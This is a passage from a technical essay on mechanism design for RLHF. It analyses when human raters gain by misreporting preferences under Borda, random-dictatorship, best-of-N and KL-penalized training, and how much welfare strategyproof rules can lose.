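Limiting the scale of the rewards doesn't stop groups from misreporting them. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) study a platform that trains one model for several groups. The platform maximizes the sum of the groups' reported rewards, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In one version, every group's highest reward must be 1 and no reward may be negative. A group can still gain by understating the value of its least favorite answer, whatever the other groups report. This result assumes that the group isn't indifferent among all the answers, that it values its least favorite above zero, and that the trained model gives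 every answer some probability. Sun and colleagues also prove that groups can usually gain by lying when their least favorite answer is worth exactly zero to them.

Raters can also understate how much they like a rival answer. Suppose the first rater values A, B and C at 1, 0.8 and 0, and the second values them at 0.4, 1 and 0. The mean rewards are 0.7, 0.9 and 0, so training leads to B. If the first rater instead reports a value of 0 for B, B's mean falls to 0.5 and training leads to A.

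If the draws average out and training settles on one answer, no other way of rescaling or combining the rewards can fully fix this. The procedure is then effectively deterministic, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies when three or more answers can win. Gibbard's 1973 version covers every kind of ballot, including numerical scores.

Sun and colleagues instead restore honesty with payments, by adapting the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves scheme, which charges participants for the losses their reports cause others. In the example with two answers, the second rater's false report makes the first rater worse off by 1, so the second rater would have to pay 1 for a gain of 0.6. Such a charge makes more sense for customers who share the cost of a model than for raters the developer pays.

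A developer who wants to keep the draw at every step can change what happens in a step. Instead of scoring the policy's own answers, the system can train the policy to imitate the drawn rater's favorite answer. In the one-parameter example, let p be the current probability of A. A rater who prefers A then contributes a gradient of 1 − p, and a rater who prefers B contributes −p, however strong their preferences are. If raters with total weight v prefer A, the average gradient is

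v(1 − p) − (1 − v)p = v − p.

The policy stops drifting when p = v. With more answers, each one's probability likewise approaches the total weight of the raters who like it best, as in the ballot draw. The match is exact if the policy can set the probabilities for each prompt freely. In a real language model, training on one prompt also affects the probabilities for others, so the match is approximate.

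### Why pooled comparisons produce Borda scores

In ordinary RLHF, each comparison usually goes to one rater. If the developer assigns comparisons at random, that rater is a random draw. These draws average out too, because the fitting loss is linear in the recorded choices. Suppose two thirds of the raters prefer a to b. If 3,000 randomly chosen raters each judge the pair once, a wins about 2,000 times. The fitted rewards are then almost the same as if every rater had judged the pair.

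Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the resulting rewards rank the answers by Borda score, and Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. It uses the earlier assumptions of equally frequent pairs, unlimited data and unconstrained rewards. Let P(y, z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z, and write σ(t) for the Bradley–Terry probability at a reward lead of t. At the best fit, a small change in y's reward cannot reduce the loss, so the slope of the loss must be zero:

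Σ [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)] = 0, summed over all rivals z.

The fitted model therefore matches y's actual total number of wins, although its predictions for individual pairs may be wrong.

If each answer also has an imaginary contest with itself, which it wins half the time, the predicted total number of wins for y is f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all answers z, including y. Because f is the same for every answer and always increases with t, an answer with more wins must have a higher reward.

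If an answer loses every comparison, lowering its reward always improves the fit, so no finite reward is best. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a penalty on the squared rewards, which keeps all rewards finite, and prove that the ranking by Borda score still holds.

They also tested the result in a simulation. Each answer had a quality q between 0 and 1. Answers with q below 0.8 were always worth q. The others were worth 2q in half the comparisons and nothing in the other half, so their average value was still q. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda scores instead of the average values. The answer with q = 1 has the highest average value but wins only 55% of its comparisons, while an answer with q just below 0.8 wins 90%.

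Borda scores therefore give little weight to the strength of a preference, but a rater can still exaggerate by moving answers up or down the ranking. Whether the rater gains from this depends on how the developer turns the scores into a policy.

### Taking the highest score or drawing in proportion to it

Suppose three raters compare four answers. Two rank them a, b, c, d, and the third ranks them b, a, c, d. The third rater values b at 1, a at 0.8, c at 0.3 and d at 0. The table shows what happens if this rater falsely reports b, c, d, a.

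| | a | b | c | d | Third rater's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda score, honest | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | |
| Borda score, false report | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 | |
| Highest score wins, honest | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Highest score wins, false report | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Proportional draw, honest | 0.444 | 0.389 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.794 |
| Proportional draw, false report | 0.333 | 0.389 | 0.222 | 0.056 | 0.722 |

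The third rater wants the policy to switch from a to b, and only has to claim that c and d are better than a. This reverses two of their six comparisons, and they can still compare a and b truthfully. The false claims give b the highest score, so a policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer switches to b, even though two of the three raters still prefer a to each of the other answers.

The fitted rewards change in the same way. Suppose the developer minimizes the average loss summed over the six pairs, plus 0.05 times the sum of the squared rewards. Then a's reward is 0.46 above b's with honest reports and 0.37 below it after the lie.

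If the policy draws an answer in proportion to its Borda score, the same lie lowers the third rater's expected utility by 0.072. It moves a probability of 1/18 from a to c and another 1/18 from a to d, and leaves b's probability unchanged. The third rater prefers a to both c and d, so the lie would lower their expected utility on any utility scale that fits their ranking.

The proportional draw is strategyproof because it gives the same lottery as letting a random rater choose between a random pair of answers. With six pairs and three raters, there are 18 equally likely combinations. Answer a wins eight of them, b seven, c three and d none. With n raters and m answers, there are n × m(m − 1)/2 combinations, and an answer's Borda score is the number it wins.

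Each combination is both a one-voter rule and a two-option rule, so the whole procedure is the kind of mixture that Gibbard's 1977 theorem requires. The third rater's lie changes the result only when the system draws this rater with the pair a and c or the pair a and d. In both cases, the lie replaces a with an answer the rater likes less. Brandt and colleagues call this procedure the randomized Borda rule and note that several authors rediscovered it, apparently without knowing Barberà's work.

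The same contrast applies to other ways of scoring places on a ballot. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) distinguishes rules that choose the option with the highest total score from "point-voting schemes", which draw an option with probability proportional to its total score. For example, the harmonic rule uses scores of 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. It draws in proportion to these scores half the time and picks an option uniformly at random the other half. Raters have no reason to lie, because the scores never increase down the ballot.

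A developer can also make the proportional draw with a pooled reward model. The system picks two candidate answers uniformly at random and chooses between them using the fitted Bradley–Terry probability. Because the model predicts the correct total number of wins for each answer, each answer's chance of being chosen is proportional to its Borda score. A penalty on the rewards shifts these chances slightly.

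However, the draw picks c one time in six, even though all three raters prefer both a and b to c. Under the ballot draw, a would win with probability 2/3 and b with probability 1/3. The third rater's lie wouldn't change that either, because b remains at the top of their ballot.

Some developers replace the individual judgments of each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the rewards. Halpern and colleagues note that the fit then ranks answers by Copeland score, the number of other answers each one beats by majority vote. The third rater's lie no longer works, because answer a still wins each of its comparisons by two votes to one.

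Raters can still gain from other lies when the system chooses the answer with the highest Copeland score. Suppose three raters rank answers a, b and c in the orders abc, bca and cab. Each answer wins one majority contest, so the system breaks the tie by lot. If the first rater falsely reports bac, b wins both its contests. The lie benefits that rater if they value b at more than 0.5, on a scale where a is worth 1 and c is worth 0. Drawing an answer in proportion to its Copeland score removes the incentive to lie, because it gives the same lottery as the pair draw, in which the raters vote on a random pair.

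### When RLHF matches a random dictatorship

Wojtowicz and colleagues identify conditions under which drawing one rater for each comparison gives the same result as a random dictatorship. They start with the familiar assumptions that each query has two answers, that utilities are weighted sums of known features, that training and deployment have the same mix of queries, and that the model chooses between answers with its fitted Bradley–Terry probabilities.

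Under these assumptions, their Proposition 4 states that pooled RLHF has the same impact as a "random-labeler" rule. For each query, this rule draws one of its raters with probability equal to that rater's share of the labels, and gives the answer that rater picks. Since a model's impact determines everyone's expected welfare, each rater's expected welfare is the same under the trained model as under the random-labeler rule.

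The proof uses the same zero-slope condition as the Borda result, with features in place of a separate reward for each answer. At the best fit, the average over all queries of

(share of labels for y − model's probability of y) × (features of y − features of z)

is zero for every feature. The trained model therefore delivers the same average features as the raters' recorded choices. As in the example about answer length, its probabilities on individual queries may still differ. The raters don't have to follow the Bradley–Terry model for this to hold, and their labels can be noisy.

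A hypothetical case from Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrates this result. A company trains a chatbot to help high school students with college admissions, using feedback from its customers. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the labels favor an answer that leaves the grant out. A policy that always gives the answer with the higher reward never mentions the grant. If this is the only query, a policy that uses the fitted probabilities mentions it 20% of the time, which is how often a randomly drawn customer would choose the answer that includes it.

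Noisy labels let raters exaggerate, so Proposition 4 alone doesn't make RLHF strategyproof. Corollary 1 therefore also requires noise-free choices. RLHF then becomes what Wojtowicz and colleagues call a voting-by-issues rule. Each query has its own vote, in which support for an answer never lowers its probability and a unanimous choice always wins.

Every rule of this kind is strategyproof for the same reason as random dictatorship. Utilities add up across queries, so a rater does best by voting honestly on each one.

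RLHF is a random dictatorship only if each rater's share of the labels is also the same on every query. Suppose a doctor provides 80% of the labels on medical queries and 20% on legal ones, while a lawyer provides the rest. The trained model then has the same effect as a rule that follows the doctor 80% of the time on medical queries and 20% on legal ones. Both experts still do best by reporting honestly, but no single set of weights describes their influence. Wojtowicz and colleagues explain that the 1977 theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes raters can have any preferences over outcomes. Here, each rater's utility must be a sum of utilities from separate queries, which allows more rules to be strategyproof.

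The developer must also decide who labels which query. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that raters can influence a model through the comparisons they provide as well as their labels. If raters could skip queries, the doctor could gain influence by labeling only those where they expect the lawyer to disagree.

Corollary 1 is consistent with the four-answer example, where the third rater always reported clear preferences and still gained by lying, because the developer uses the fitted rewards differently in the two cases. Corollary 1 assumes that the deployed model chooses between two given answers, and that each pair comes up as often as it did in training. In the four-answer example, this would mean showing the model one of the six pairs at random. The result would be the proportional draw, under which the third rater wouldn't gain from the lie. The drawn rater is a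 dictator only over the pair, so c can win even though nobody ranks it first.

A chatbot that writes its own answer can choose from all four. If the developer trains it toward the highest reward, it gives the answer with the top Borda score, and the third rater's lie works. Corollary 1 therefore suits open-ended conversation less well than it suits systems that face two given alternatives, such as a program that decides which of two patients should receive a kidney.

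## Checking that training has not restored a reason to misreport

Several ordinary training choices can give raters a reason to misreport even when the draw does not. A developer can find most of them by changing one rater's data and checking the effect.

### The KL penalty rewards exaggeration

Suppose the system has drawn one rater and trains the policy on that rater's reward model alone, with the usual KL penalty at weight β = 1. Two answers start out equally likely, and their true rewards for this rater are 1 and 0. If the rater reports honestly, the trained policy gives the better answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)) = 0.731. If the rater reports a reward of 5 instead of 1, the probability rises to 0.993. The rater's true expected utility equals this probability, so the lie gains them 0.262 whenever the system draws them, or 0.026 on average with ten equally weighted raters.

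Raters who only compare pairs can exaggerate just as easily, by picking the better answer more consistently than they honestly would.

Putting all rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. A rater who values three equally likely answers at 1, 0.6 and 0 gets an expected utility of 0.688 from an honest report, and 0.703 from claiming that the middle answer is worth 0. Changing the penalty doesn't remove the incentive either. Sun and colleagues prove that groups gain by understating their least favorite answer under a family of penalties that includes KL, chi-squared and total variation.

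The method that works uses the drawn rater's reports only to rank answers. For each prompt, the system samples N answers from the starting model and returns the one that the drawn rater ranks highest. This is best-of-N sampling, a common way to improve a model's answers without further training. Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that multiplying the rewards by a positive constant doesn't change which answer best-of-N picks, so a rater gains nothing by scaling up all their reports, for example by reporting 5 instead of 1.

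The rule meets both of Gibbard's conditions. If the sampled answers are fixed and the drawn rater moves y above x, the answer ranked just ahead of it, the result changes only when the sample contains both and the rater ranks all the other sampled answers lower. In that case y wins instead of x. No other answer's probability changes, so the rule is localized. Moving y up never lowers its probability, so the rule is nonperverse. Averaging over samples and raters preserves both properties, provided that no report affects which answers the system samples or which rater it draws.

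The table shows the probabilities for two samples from a starting model that gives a, b and c with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Drawn rater's ranking | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| b, a, c | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| a, c, b | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

Each swap moves probability only between the two answers that trade places, but the lottery is somewhat inefficient because c wins 4% of the time even if every rater ranks it last. Drawing more samples makes this rarer but moves the policy further from its starting point. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) discusses an upper bound on the resulting KL divergence, which for N samples is log N − (N − 1)/N. This is 0.19 for two samples, 1.84 for 16 and 3.17 for 64. The developer can therefore choose N instead of β.

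Some variants give raters a reason to misreport again. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a version that approximates the KL-penalized policy, and raters benefit from exaggeration there for the same reason as before. If a developer samples from a policy that earlier reports have shaped, raters can also influence which answers they will later choose from.

In practice, a fitted reward model ranks the answers, and it makes mistakes. As N grows, best-of-N more often selects answers that the reward model overrates, and a rater who foresees this might misreport their preferences to compensate. Sriraman and Block measure the error by how often the fitted and true rewards disagree about which of two sampled answers is better. The developer can estimate this rate from comparisons by the same rater that were not used to fit the model.

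### Raters who choose inconsistently

Pooled RLHF can match a random dictatorship if each query has two answers and raters choose without noise. Wojtowicz and colleagues show in an appendix that if raters instead choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities, and each rater's share of the labels is the same on every query, a rater gains by multiplying all their reported preferences by any number above 1. The gain always increases with the multiplier, so there is no best report.

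Suppose two equally weighted raters disagree about a single query, and each has a true lead of 1 for their favorite answer, so that an honest rater picks it 73% of the time. If both are honest, the model gives each answer half the time. If one rater always picks their favorite, that answer's share of the labels rises to (1 + 0.269)/2, or 63%, and the model gives it 63% of the time. If the other rater does the same, the split returns to 50%.

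When all raters exaggerate without limit, the trained model approaches the random dictatorship that the developer wanted. Exaggeration harms raters who show their doubts, because they lose influence to those who don't.

A further corollary bounds the difference in impact between the trained model and the random dictatorship. Let m be the strength of a rater's weakest preference on any query, and let η measure how consistently raters choose, so that the rater picks their favorite on that query with probability 1/(1 + exp(−ηm)). The difference is at most the average size of the feature differences times the weighted average of exp(−ηm) over raters. The value of exp(−ηm) is 0.37 for ηm = 1, 0.05 for ηm = 3 and 0.007 for ηm = 5. The bound is loose for any rater who is nearly indifferent on even one query. A penalty on the size of the fitted parameters, which developers often add for stability,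 shifts the impact further.

The developer can reduce the incentive to misreport by turning each rater's labels into one firm choice per query before pooling them. The developer could ask the same question several times and take the rater's majority answer. If the repeated answers are independent, a rater who picks their favorite 73% of the time will have it as their majority answer 82% of the time when asked three times and 88% when asked five times. The developer could also fit each rater's preferences separately and record only which answer the fit favors. Exaggeration doesn't change which answer that is, although estimation error can.

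### Lowering the sampling temperature

Sampling at temperature T raises each answer's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Language models apply this to one token at a time, so the effect on whole answers is less regular but in the same direction.

If a prompt has two answers and the raters' votes on that prompt alone set the probabilities, lowering the temperature gives raters no reason to misreport. The minority loses influence, since an answer with 60% of the votes gets a probability of 69% at T = 0.5 and 100% at T = 0. But an extra vote never lowers an answer's probability, so this remains a voting-by-issues rule, which is strategyproof when raters' utilities add up across prompts.

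With three or more answers, T = 0.5 turns the ballot draw into the squared-vote rule, which rewards some false reports.

Even with only two answers per query, raters can have a reason to misreport when one set of parameters serves many queries. Suppose ten equally weighted raters vote on three queries. Compared with the second answer, the first answer is one unit more accurate on the first query, one unit warmer on the second, and both on the third. One rater values accuracy at 3 and warmth at −1, so the first answers are worth 3, −1 and 2 to them, and the second answers are worth 0. The table shows what happens if this rater pretends to like warmth.

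| | Accuracy query | Warmth query | Query with both | Rater's total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for the first answer, honest | 3 | 8 | 4 | |
| Votes for the first answer, false report | 3 | 9 | 4 | |
| T = 1, honest | 24% | 74% | 46% | 0.90 |
| T = 1, false report | 20% | 80% | 50% | 0.80 |
| T = 0, honest | 0% | 100% | 0% | −1 |
| T = 0, false report | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0 |

The false vote raises the fitted weight on warmth, which also helps the first answer on the last query. At T = 1, the rater loses more on the other two queries than they gain on the last. At T = 0, they would lose those two anyway, so lying does no harm there and turns a certain loss on the last query into a tie.

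A developer who wants sharper answers should therefore lower the temperature inside each rater's own policy and then draw the rater. This also weakens the effect of the KL penalty. In the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 0, the probability of an honest rater's better answer rises from 0.731 at T = 1 to 0.993 at T = 0.2.

### Reward models that share parameters

When raters' reward models share parameters, one rater's labels can change what the system does after drawing somebody else.

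Suppose the system estimates each rater's lead for answer a over answer b as 80% of their own reported lead plus 20% of the average over all raters. It then draws a rater at random and returns that rater's estimated favorite. One of two raters prefers a by 0.5, and the other prefers b by 1. With honest reports, the estimate for the rater who prefers a is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−0.25) = 0.35, so each answer wins half the time. If the rater who prefers b claims to prefer it by 9, that estimate falls to −0.45, and the system returns b whichever rater it draws.

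Wojtowicz and colleagues derive how a pooled fit changes when one label gets slightly more weight. The change is proportional to the difference between how often the rater picks an answer and how often the model predicts that choice, and it affects every query with related features. Surprising labels therefore have the most influence, which again gives raters a reason to exaggerate.

Freezing the shared part in advance removes this channel, but a developer can easily overlook others. One rater's labels still affect the other raters' policies if the developer rescales rewards using everyone's data, or stops training when a score averaged over all raters peaks.

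### Screening, quality weights and duplicate accounts

A developer who fixes the raters' weights in advance may still let their reports affect those weights through quality control. When OpenAI recruited labelers for its InstructGPT models, it "soft" rejected those who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). Such a filter makes sense if raters are supposed to apply the developer's standards, but it gives them a reason to lie if they are supposed to express their own preferences. A rater who honestly agrees with the researchers on 70 of 100 screening questions can change five answers to match theirs, pass, and label honestly from then on.

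Filters for consistency also give raters a reason to misreport, because a rater who is torn does better by pretending to be sure. Such filters can change the results considerably, as when Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a method by Hao and Duan that adjusts raters' weights over time to reward accuracy. They note that it assumes raters care about the estimated rewards and not the final policy, so it may not deter a rater who wants a particular model. A developer can instead keep the weights fixed and pay for careful work. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes peer-prediction payments, which can make honest answers worthwhile even when nobody can check them against a known truth. But the payment has to be worth more to the rater than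 their influence on the model.

Strategyproofness also doesn't prevent a person from gaining influence by holding several accounts, since all of them can report that person's true preferences. If ten people each have one equally weighted account, each person has a 10% chance of being selected. Someone who adds a second account raises their chance to 2/11, or about 18%, and someone who holds five accounts has a 5/14 chance, or about 36%.

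Voting rules offer little protection against raters who use several accounts. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) calls a rule strongly false-name-proof if a voter never benefits from casting several votes, whether identical or different. When voters may have any preferences, the only such rules are constant ones, which ignore the ballots. Lotteries allow slightly more. The system can draw two answers and return the one that every account prefers, or toss a coin if the accounts disagree. Extra accounts never help under this rule, but in a large group almost every decision becomes a coin toss.

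The practical remedy is to verify identities, or to invite people from a list made before recruitment began, so that signing up twice doesn't give anyone an extra chance of being selected. Real people can still coordinate, but they control only their combined weight.

### Models that fail to follow a stated lottery

A single model can replace a random draw among raters only if it gives each answer with the intended probability. Many models do this badly when prompted to. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on six families of distributions. For five of them, the model correctly named the family and parameters at least 90% of the time, but its samples were still far from the requested distribution. When asked to toss a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, it gave heads a probability of 67.8%.

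Larger models can fail too. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times to choose between two answers with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and it gave the first answer every time. In OLMo-2, whose developers released the model from every stage of training, the error grew with each stage after pretraining. Both papers used models from around 2024, so developers should measure this error in the model they plan to deploy, after its last training stage.

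If a lottery among raters collapses like this, the probability of the minority's answer falls from 30% to zero. The model then behaves like a rule that picks the answer with the most votes, which isn't strategyproof when there are three or more answers.

Adjusting the temperature can't repair the loss. Jang and colleagues found gaps of 14 or more between the two highest log-probabilities on some targets. Restoring a 70/30 split from a gap of 14 would take a temperature near 17, but the interface allows at most 2. Arabi and colleagues used the correct answers to choose the best temperature for each target and still removed only 19% of the error.

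Further training works better. Arabi and colleagues sample a group of answers to the same prompt and reward each one by twice the difference between its target probability and its frequency among the others. This makes overproduced answers rarer and underproduced ones more common. The coin's probability of heads fell to 4.1%, and the error fell by 36% on five families of distributions that were not in the training. The error fell by 80% to 92% on test questions that stated how a country's population had answered an opinion survey, or the colors in an urn. The method needs a finite list of outcomes, so it doesn't yet cover free-form answers.

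Keeping the lottery outside the model is simpler. Ordinary code can draw the rater and load that rater's adapter. If the developer has only one model, they can ask it to write out the probabilities and let code make the draw. GPT-4o's written probabilities differed from the targets by an average of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at least 0.43 for its samples. The small Qwen model's written probabilities were as poor as its samples, so the developer needs to check written probabilities too.

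### Testing the whole procedure

The developer can audit the complete procedure by running it twice with the same random seeds and changing one rater's data between runs. For some changes, the correct result is known, and the developer can check for it without knowing anyone's utilities.

| Change to one rater's data | Result if the draw still works |
|---|---|
| Multiply their reported preferences by 5 | Every policy stays the same |
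| Swap two neighboring answers in their ranking | Only those two answers' probabilities change, and the one that moves up doesn't lose |
| Remove all their labels | The other raters' policies stay the same |
| Change their answers to screening questions | Their chance of selection stays the same |
| Register them again under another name | The system rejects the second account |

The swap test remains useful when a developer knows that some rankings never occur, for instance because nobody prefers a garbled answer. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (2023) notes that every strategyproof scheme passes both of Gibbard's tests whatever rankings are possible, so a failure always means that some rater could gain by lying. Passing every swap proves the scheme strategyproof if raters may have any ranking.

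To measure how much a rater can gain by misreporting, the developer needs a rater whose utilities they know. They can take a reward model fitted to a real person, treat it as that person's true utility, and generate honest labels from it. They then train one policy on the honest labels and others on several false versions, and score each policy with the true utility. The false versions should include exaggerating preferences, ranking a strong rival to the rater's favorite last, and pretending to care about a feature that doesn't matter to the rater. Sun and colleagues report that experiments with real language models confirmed that raters can gain by misreporting.

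Kleine Buening and colleagues call a method ε-strategyproof if no misreport can raise a rater's expected utility by more than ε. The largest gain found in the audit is a lower bound on ε, because a misreport that the developer didn't try may produce a larger gain. Some gain is likely even in a sound design, since the system has to estimate preferences from limited data. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gain for their own method, which combines raters' estimates by taking medians. The bound halves when each rater judges four times as many comparisons.

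The developer should measure the gain from misreporting separately for the runs in which the system draws the rater under test. In the KL example with ten raters, lying gains the rater 0.262 in those runs but only 0.026 averaged over all runs. For the gain to be twice the sampling error, the developer needs at most about 30 answers from each version when measuring only those runs, and up to 2,900 when averaging over all runs.

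## Estimating the welfare lost

Suppose ten raters each have a private favorite answer that is worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else, and all ten value an eleventh answer at 0.9. A random dictatorship with equal weights never picks the eleventh answer, because nobody ranks it first. Whichever private favorite wins, one rater gets 1 and the other nine get 0, so mean welfare is 0.1, compared with 0.9 for the eleventh answer.

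The approximation ratio, a common summary of such a loss, is the welfare a rule achieves divided by the highest achievable welfare. Here it is 0.1/0.9, or 11%.

### What an equal draw guarantees

With ten raters, the ratio can't fall much lower. If no reward is negative, a draw with equal weights among k raters always achieves at least 1/k of the optimum. To prove this, let y be the option with the highest total welfare, and let uᵢ(y) be its reward to rater i. The system draws rater i with probability 1/k and picks their favorite, which is worth at least uᵢ(y) to them. The other raters' rewards can only add to the total. So

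expected total welfare ≥ (1/k) × [u₁(y) + … + uₖ(y)] = (1/k) × highest total welfare.

With unequal weights, the same argument guarantees a fraction equal to the smallest weight. The proof compares rewards only within each rater, so it holds even if one rater's rewards are a thousand times larger than another's.

The ten-rater example comes close to this limit. If the shared answer is worth 0.99 to everyone instead of 0.9, the ratio is 10.1%.

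For a pool of 1,000 raters, the 1/k guarantee is only 1/1,000 of the optimum, but the worst case arises only when the raters have almost nothing in common except a second choice. If the raters form four equally large blocs, and everyone within a bloc has the same preferences, the draw achieves at least a quarter of the optimum, because each bloc is equivalent to a single rater.

### Whether another strategyproof method can guarantee more

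Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the optimal welfare (Corollary 3.6). Their Theorem 3.5 states that for every strategyproof RLHF method, there is a case in which mean welfare falls short of the optimum by at least (k − 1)/k. Their proof uses rewards between 0 and 1, so with ten raters the loss is at least 0.9 out of a possible 1. More data can't help, because the limit applies even to a method that learns every report exactly. An equal random dictatorship guarantees 1/k, as shown above, so no strategyproof method has a better worst case.

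For methods that don't use chance, the proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose a fixed dictator values a at 1 and b at almost 1, while every other rater likes b best and a least. The dictatorship picks a, which gives a total welfare of about 1, although b would have given almost k.

For methods that use chance, the March 2025 version of the proof uses a case like the ten-rater example. Each rater has a private favorite worth 1, and all of them share a second choice worth almost 1. The proof treats every strategyproof scheme as a mixture of dictatorships and two-option rules. A dictatorship never picks the shared second choice, and a two-option rule can choose between only two of the many answers that might be it.

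Gibbard's theorem also allows other one-voter rules, such as tossing a coin between the drawn rater's first and second choices. In the case used in the proof, this rule picks the shared answer half the time, so with ten raters it achieves about 55% of the optimum, compared with 10% for random dictatorship.

Moving the shared answer further down everyone's ballot restores the limit. Suppose each rater has L private answers, each worth almost 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the other raters. Each rater ranks the shared answer just below these and still values it at almost 1.

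Under any strategyproof one-voter rule, Gibbard's two tests imply that an answer's probability depends only on which answers the rater ranks above it, and that it can't rise when another answer moves above it. Each of the rater's top L + 1 answers therefore has at least the probability it would have if the rater ranked it last among them. Their actual probabilities sum to at most 1, so their last-place probabilities average at most 1/(L + 1).

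Because a rule might favor one particular answer, we assign the roles at random among m = kL + 1 answers. The shared answer's average probability is then at most 1/(L + 1) under a one-voter rule and 2/m under a two-option rule. With three or more raters, 2/m is at most 1/(L + 1), so at least one assignment must give the shared answer a probability of at most 1/(L + 1) under the whole scheme. With ten raters, this limits the approximation ratio to about 55% if each has one private answer, 19% if each has nine, and 10.9% if each has 99. As L grows, the limit approaches 1/k, so Theorem 3.5 holds for every method that uses only rankings.

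The proof has a second gap for RLHF methods that also use the strength of preferences. It assigns one fixed set of rewards to each ranking, so it establishes honesty only for raters with exactly those rewards, but Gibbard's theorem requires honesty on every utility scale that fits the ranking.

Corollary 3.6 has a shorter proof that doesn't need Gibbard's theorem. Suppose each of k raters has a different favorite, with a reward of 0.01 for it and 0 for every other option. The favorites' probabilities sum to at most 1, so the method chooses at least one of them with probability 1/k or less. If that rater's reward for it rises to 1, the probability must stay the same, because otherwise a rater with one of these two reward levels would gain by reporting the other. The best total welfare is then 1, but the method achieves at most 1/k + 0.01. Making 0.01 smaller brings this bound as close to 1/k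 as we like. The corollary holds for every strategyproof method, including those that use chance and strength of preference, as long as raters' rewards can differ in scale and there are at least k options.

In the final version, published at NeurIPS 2025, Kleine Buening and colleagues still claim that strategyproof methods must do k times worse than the optimum, but specify that this applies "in the worst case". The qualification matters because different strategyproof rules have different worst cases. The table compares some of these rules in the ten-rater example and in a second case, where all ten raters value the same answer at 1 and the other ten answers at 0.

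| Rule | Chance of the shared answer | Mean welfare, private favorites | Mean welfare, common favorite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 0% | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Pair draw | 18% | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Coin toss between the drawn rater's top two | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Highest total reward (not strategyproof) | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

A developer who expects raters to have different favorites but similar second choices might therefore prefer the coin toss, although the coin toss would lose half the available welfare on prompts where all raters agree.

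The shared answer in the ten-rater example also beats every other answer by majority vote, since nine of the ten raters prefer it to any given private favorite. With eleven answers, Brandt and colleagues' limit of 2/m means that no strategyproof scheme can guarantee such a majority winner more than a 2/11 chance of being chosen, or about 18%. The pair draw gives it exactly that chance. The coin toss does better in this example, but it guarantees no chance to a majority winner that raters rank third or lower.

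Random dictatorship never chooses an option that is nobody's favorite, even if that option wins every pairwise vote. But an answer that 60% of equally weighted raters like best has a 60% chance of being chosen, however many other answers there are. Losses like those in the ten-rater case occur only when there is a good compromise that few people rank first.

### Why the loss can look unlimited

Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a seemingly contradictory result. Their Proposition 3 states that random dictatorship guarantees no positive fraction of the optimal welfare, whatever the raters' weights in the draw. The proposition assumes only that the welfare of more than one rater counts and that models can differ in at least two independent ways.

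The results differ because they use different baselines for welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to a coin flip, so it can be negative. The proof of the 1/k guarantee then fails because the other raters' rewards can lower the total.

Suppose ten raters face a single query. One rater values answer y at 12 and answer z at 0. The other nine each value y at 0 and z at 1.

| | Total reward | Gain over a coin flip |
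|---|---|---|
| Always y | 12 | 1.5 |
| Coin flip | 10.5 | 0 |
| Random dictatorship | 9.3 | −1.2 |

Random dictatorship achieves 78% of the highest total reward, but it does worse than a coin flip because 90% of the time it follows one of the nine raters with weak preferences instead of the one with a lot at stake. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a similar worst case, in which one person or a small group has a very strong preference and a large majority has a weak opposing one.

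In their proof, the strong preferences cancel out, leaving only a small common interest. A version with two raters and two equally frequent queries illustrates this. The table shows how much each rater prefers the first answer to the second.

| | First query | Second query |
|---|---|---|
| First rater | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Second rater | −0.9 | −1.1 |

The raters disagree on both queries, but each cares more about a different one. The best model gives each rater their preferred answer on the query they care about more, so each gains 0.05 over a coin flip. Under random dictatorship, the drawn rater decides both queries. That rater gains 0.5 and the other loses 0.5, so the total gain is zero for any weights. Random dictatorship therefore loses the entire benefit of compromise, although this benefit is small compared with the 0.5 each rater could gain or lose in the draw.

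Proposition 6 limits the loss when raters' preferences are close together. Write θᵢ for rater i's feature weights, θ̄ for their average in the measure of welfare, and λᵢ for the rater's chance of selection. Then

welfare lost ≤ D × Σ λᵢ × |θᵢ − θ̄|,

where the bars stand for length and D is the largest distance between the impacts of any two achievable models. D is never larger than the average size of the feature difference between the two answers to a query.

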